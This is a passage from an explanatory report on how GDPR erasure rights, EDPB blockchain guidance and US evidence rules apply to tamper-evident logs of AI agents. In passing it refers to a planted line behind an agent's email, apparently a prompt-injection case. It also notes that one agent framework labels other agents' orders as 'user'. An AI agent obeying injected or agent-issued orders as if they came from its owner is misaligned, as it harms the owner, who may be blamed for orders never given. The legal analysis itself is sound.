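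The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the author of the planted line asked the support company to erase the ticket, the company could refuse on that ground. The exception is a much weaker reason to keep every ticket for ten years in case one leads to a dispute. A company could more easily justify keeping full content for a few months, and longer for actions such as sending files outside the company.

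Tamper-evident logs also make deletion difficult, because a deleted entry looks like tampering. The usual solution is to delete the entry's content but keep its hash, so that the chain can still be verified after the personal data is gone. The flight recorder stores this content separately in encrypted form. Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on whether anyone can still connect the hash to a person.

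The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in their final version of 7 July, cover blockchains shared by several parties. They apply only in part to a chain controlled by a single organisation, but the EDPB suggests the same safeguards may be useful there. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as a reason for not deleting data, and it does not assume that data may be kept for as long as the blockchain exists.

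The guidelines consider several things a company might leave behind:

| What remains | Assessment by the EDPB |
|---|---|
| Encrypted content, without the key | Unintelligible, at least until someone breaks the encryption, unless the key had already leaked |
| A plain hash | In general, not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| A hash made with a secret key or a long random salt, without the content or the key or salt | Should no longer be linkable to the content, if the method stays secure and nothing leaked |
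| A perfectly hiding commitment, without the content or the value that opens it | Useless to anyone, because nobody can recover or recognise the data |

A salt is a random number that the software adds to the content before hashing it. Salts matter because agent logs are often predictable. If an entry consists only of "email sent to" and one of the company's 50,000 customers, anyone with the customer list could hash all 50,000 possible entries in well under a second and see which one matches. This would not work if the software had added a long random salt and later deleted it. A commitment, in the last row, serves the same purpose as a salted hash, but its secrecy does not depend on limits to computing power.

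Deleting an event's key may also fail to erase the event. The flight recorder derives each event's key from one master secret, so an operator that deletes a single key can compute it again. To erase one event and keep the others, the operator has to delete that event's content and any salt.

Deleting the content and salt while keeping the hash can satisfy the GDPR, but the EDPB does not guarantee that it will. It regards the hash as personal data while the company still has the original. It also advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even hashed or encrypted, because the data is so hard to erase afterwards. If a company has to put something there, the EDPB recommends keyed hashes and commitments. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the EDPB for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous, particularly after the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that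 the answer can depend on who holds the data. The EDPB's separate guidelines on anonymisation were still a draft in August, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

Under this guidance, the flight recorder's practice of depositing only one hash for each batch is probably the safest for an agent log, as long as the entries and their salted hashes stay on private storage. Nobody could realistically recover a name from the combined hash of a hundred salted entries. The guidelines also weaken the case for a public blockchain, and a timestamping service would often be enough instead. The EDPB wants organisations to consider other tools before any blockchain, to favour blockchains with controlled membership, and to use public ones only where public access is necessary.

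Erasing an entry's content and salt still destroys evidence. The remaining hash proves that the log had an entry in that position, but nobody can find out what the entry contained or show that a surviving copy is genuine. As with the deletion markers in Sharif's draft, somebody would have to review each erasure, ideally against a record of who requested it and why.

### Authentic records that are wrong

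The EU directive deals with getting evidence from a defendant, while two American rules make it easier to show a court that an electronic record is genuine. Both took effect in December 2017 as parts of Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, according to Joseph, a lawyer. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record, such as a building's entry log, came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a copy of data from a device, such as a hard drive, usually by showing that the hashes of the copy and the original match. Either certificate replaces a witness who would otherwise have to authenticate the record in court.

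American judges have also considered a stricter rule for evidence produced by AI. The proposed Rule 707 would cover AI evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and a party offering it without an expert witness would have to show that it is reliable. The rule probably would cover a report in which an AI analyst decides which sentence caused an email, but probably not a plain list of tool calls. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) says that the committee reviewed mixed public comments in May and decided not to put the rule forward. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would have courts consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether others can reproduce the result.

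Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The supervising committee sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer, and the advisers scheduled a symposium for October on whether they needed the rule. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

For now, lawyers have to distinguish authenticity from accuracy themselves. The official note to Rule 902(13) states that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". For example, the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined labels other agents' orders "user". An expert could truthfully certify an unaltered transcript from that version, and a court that relied on the label could still blame the owner for an order the owner never gave.
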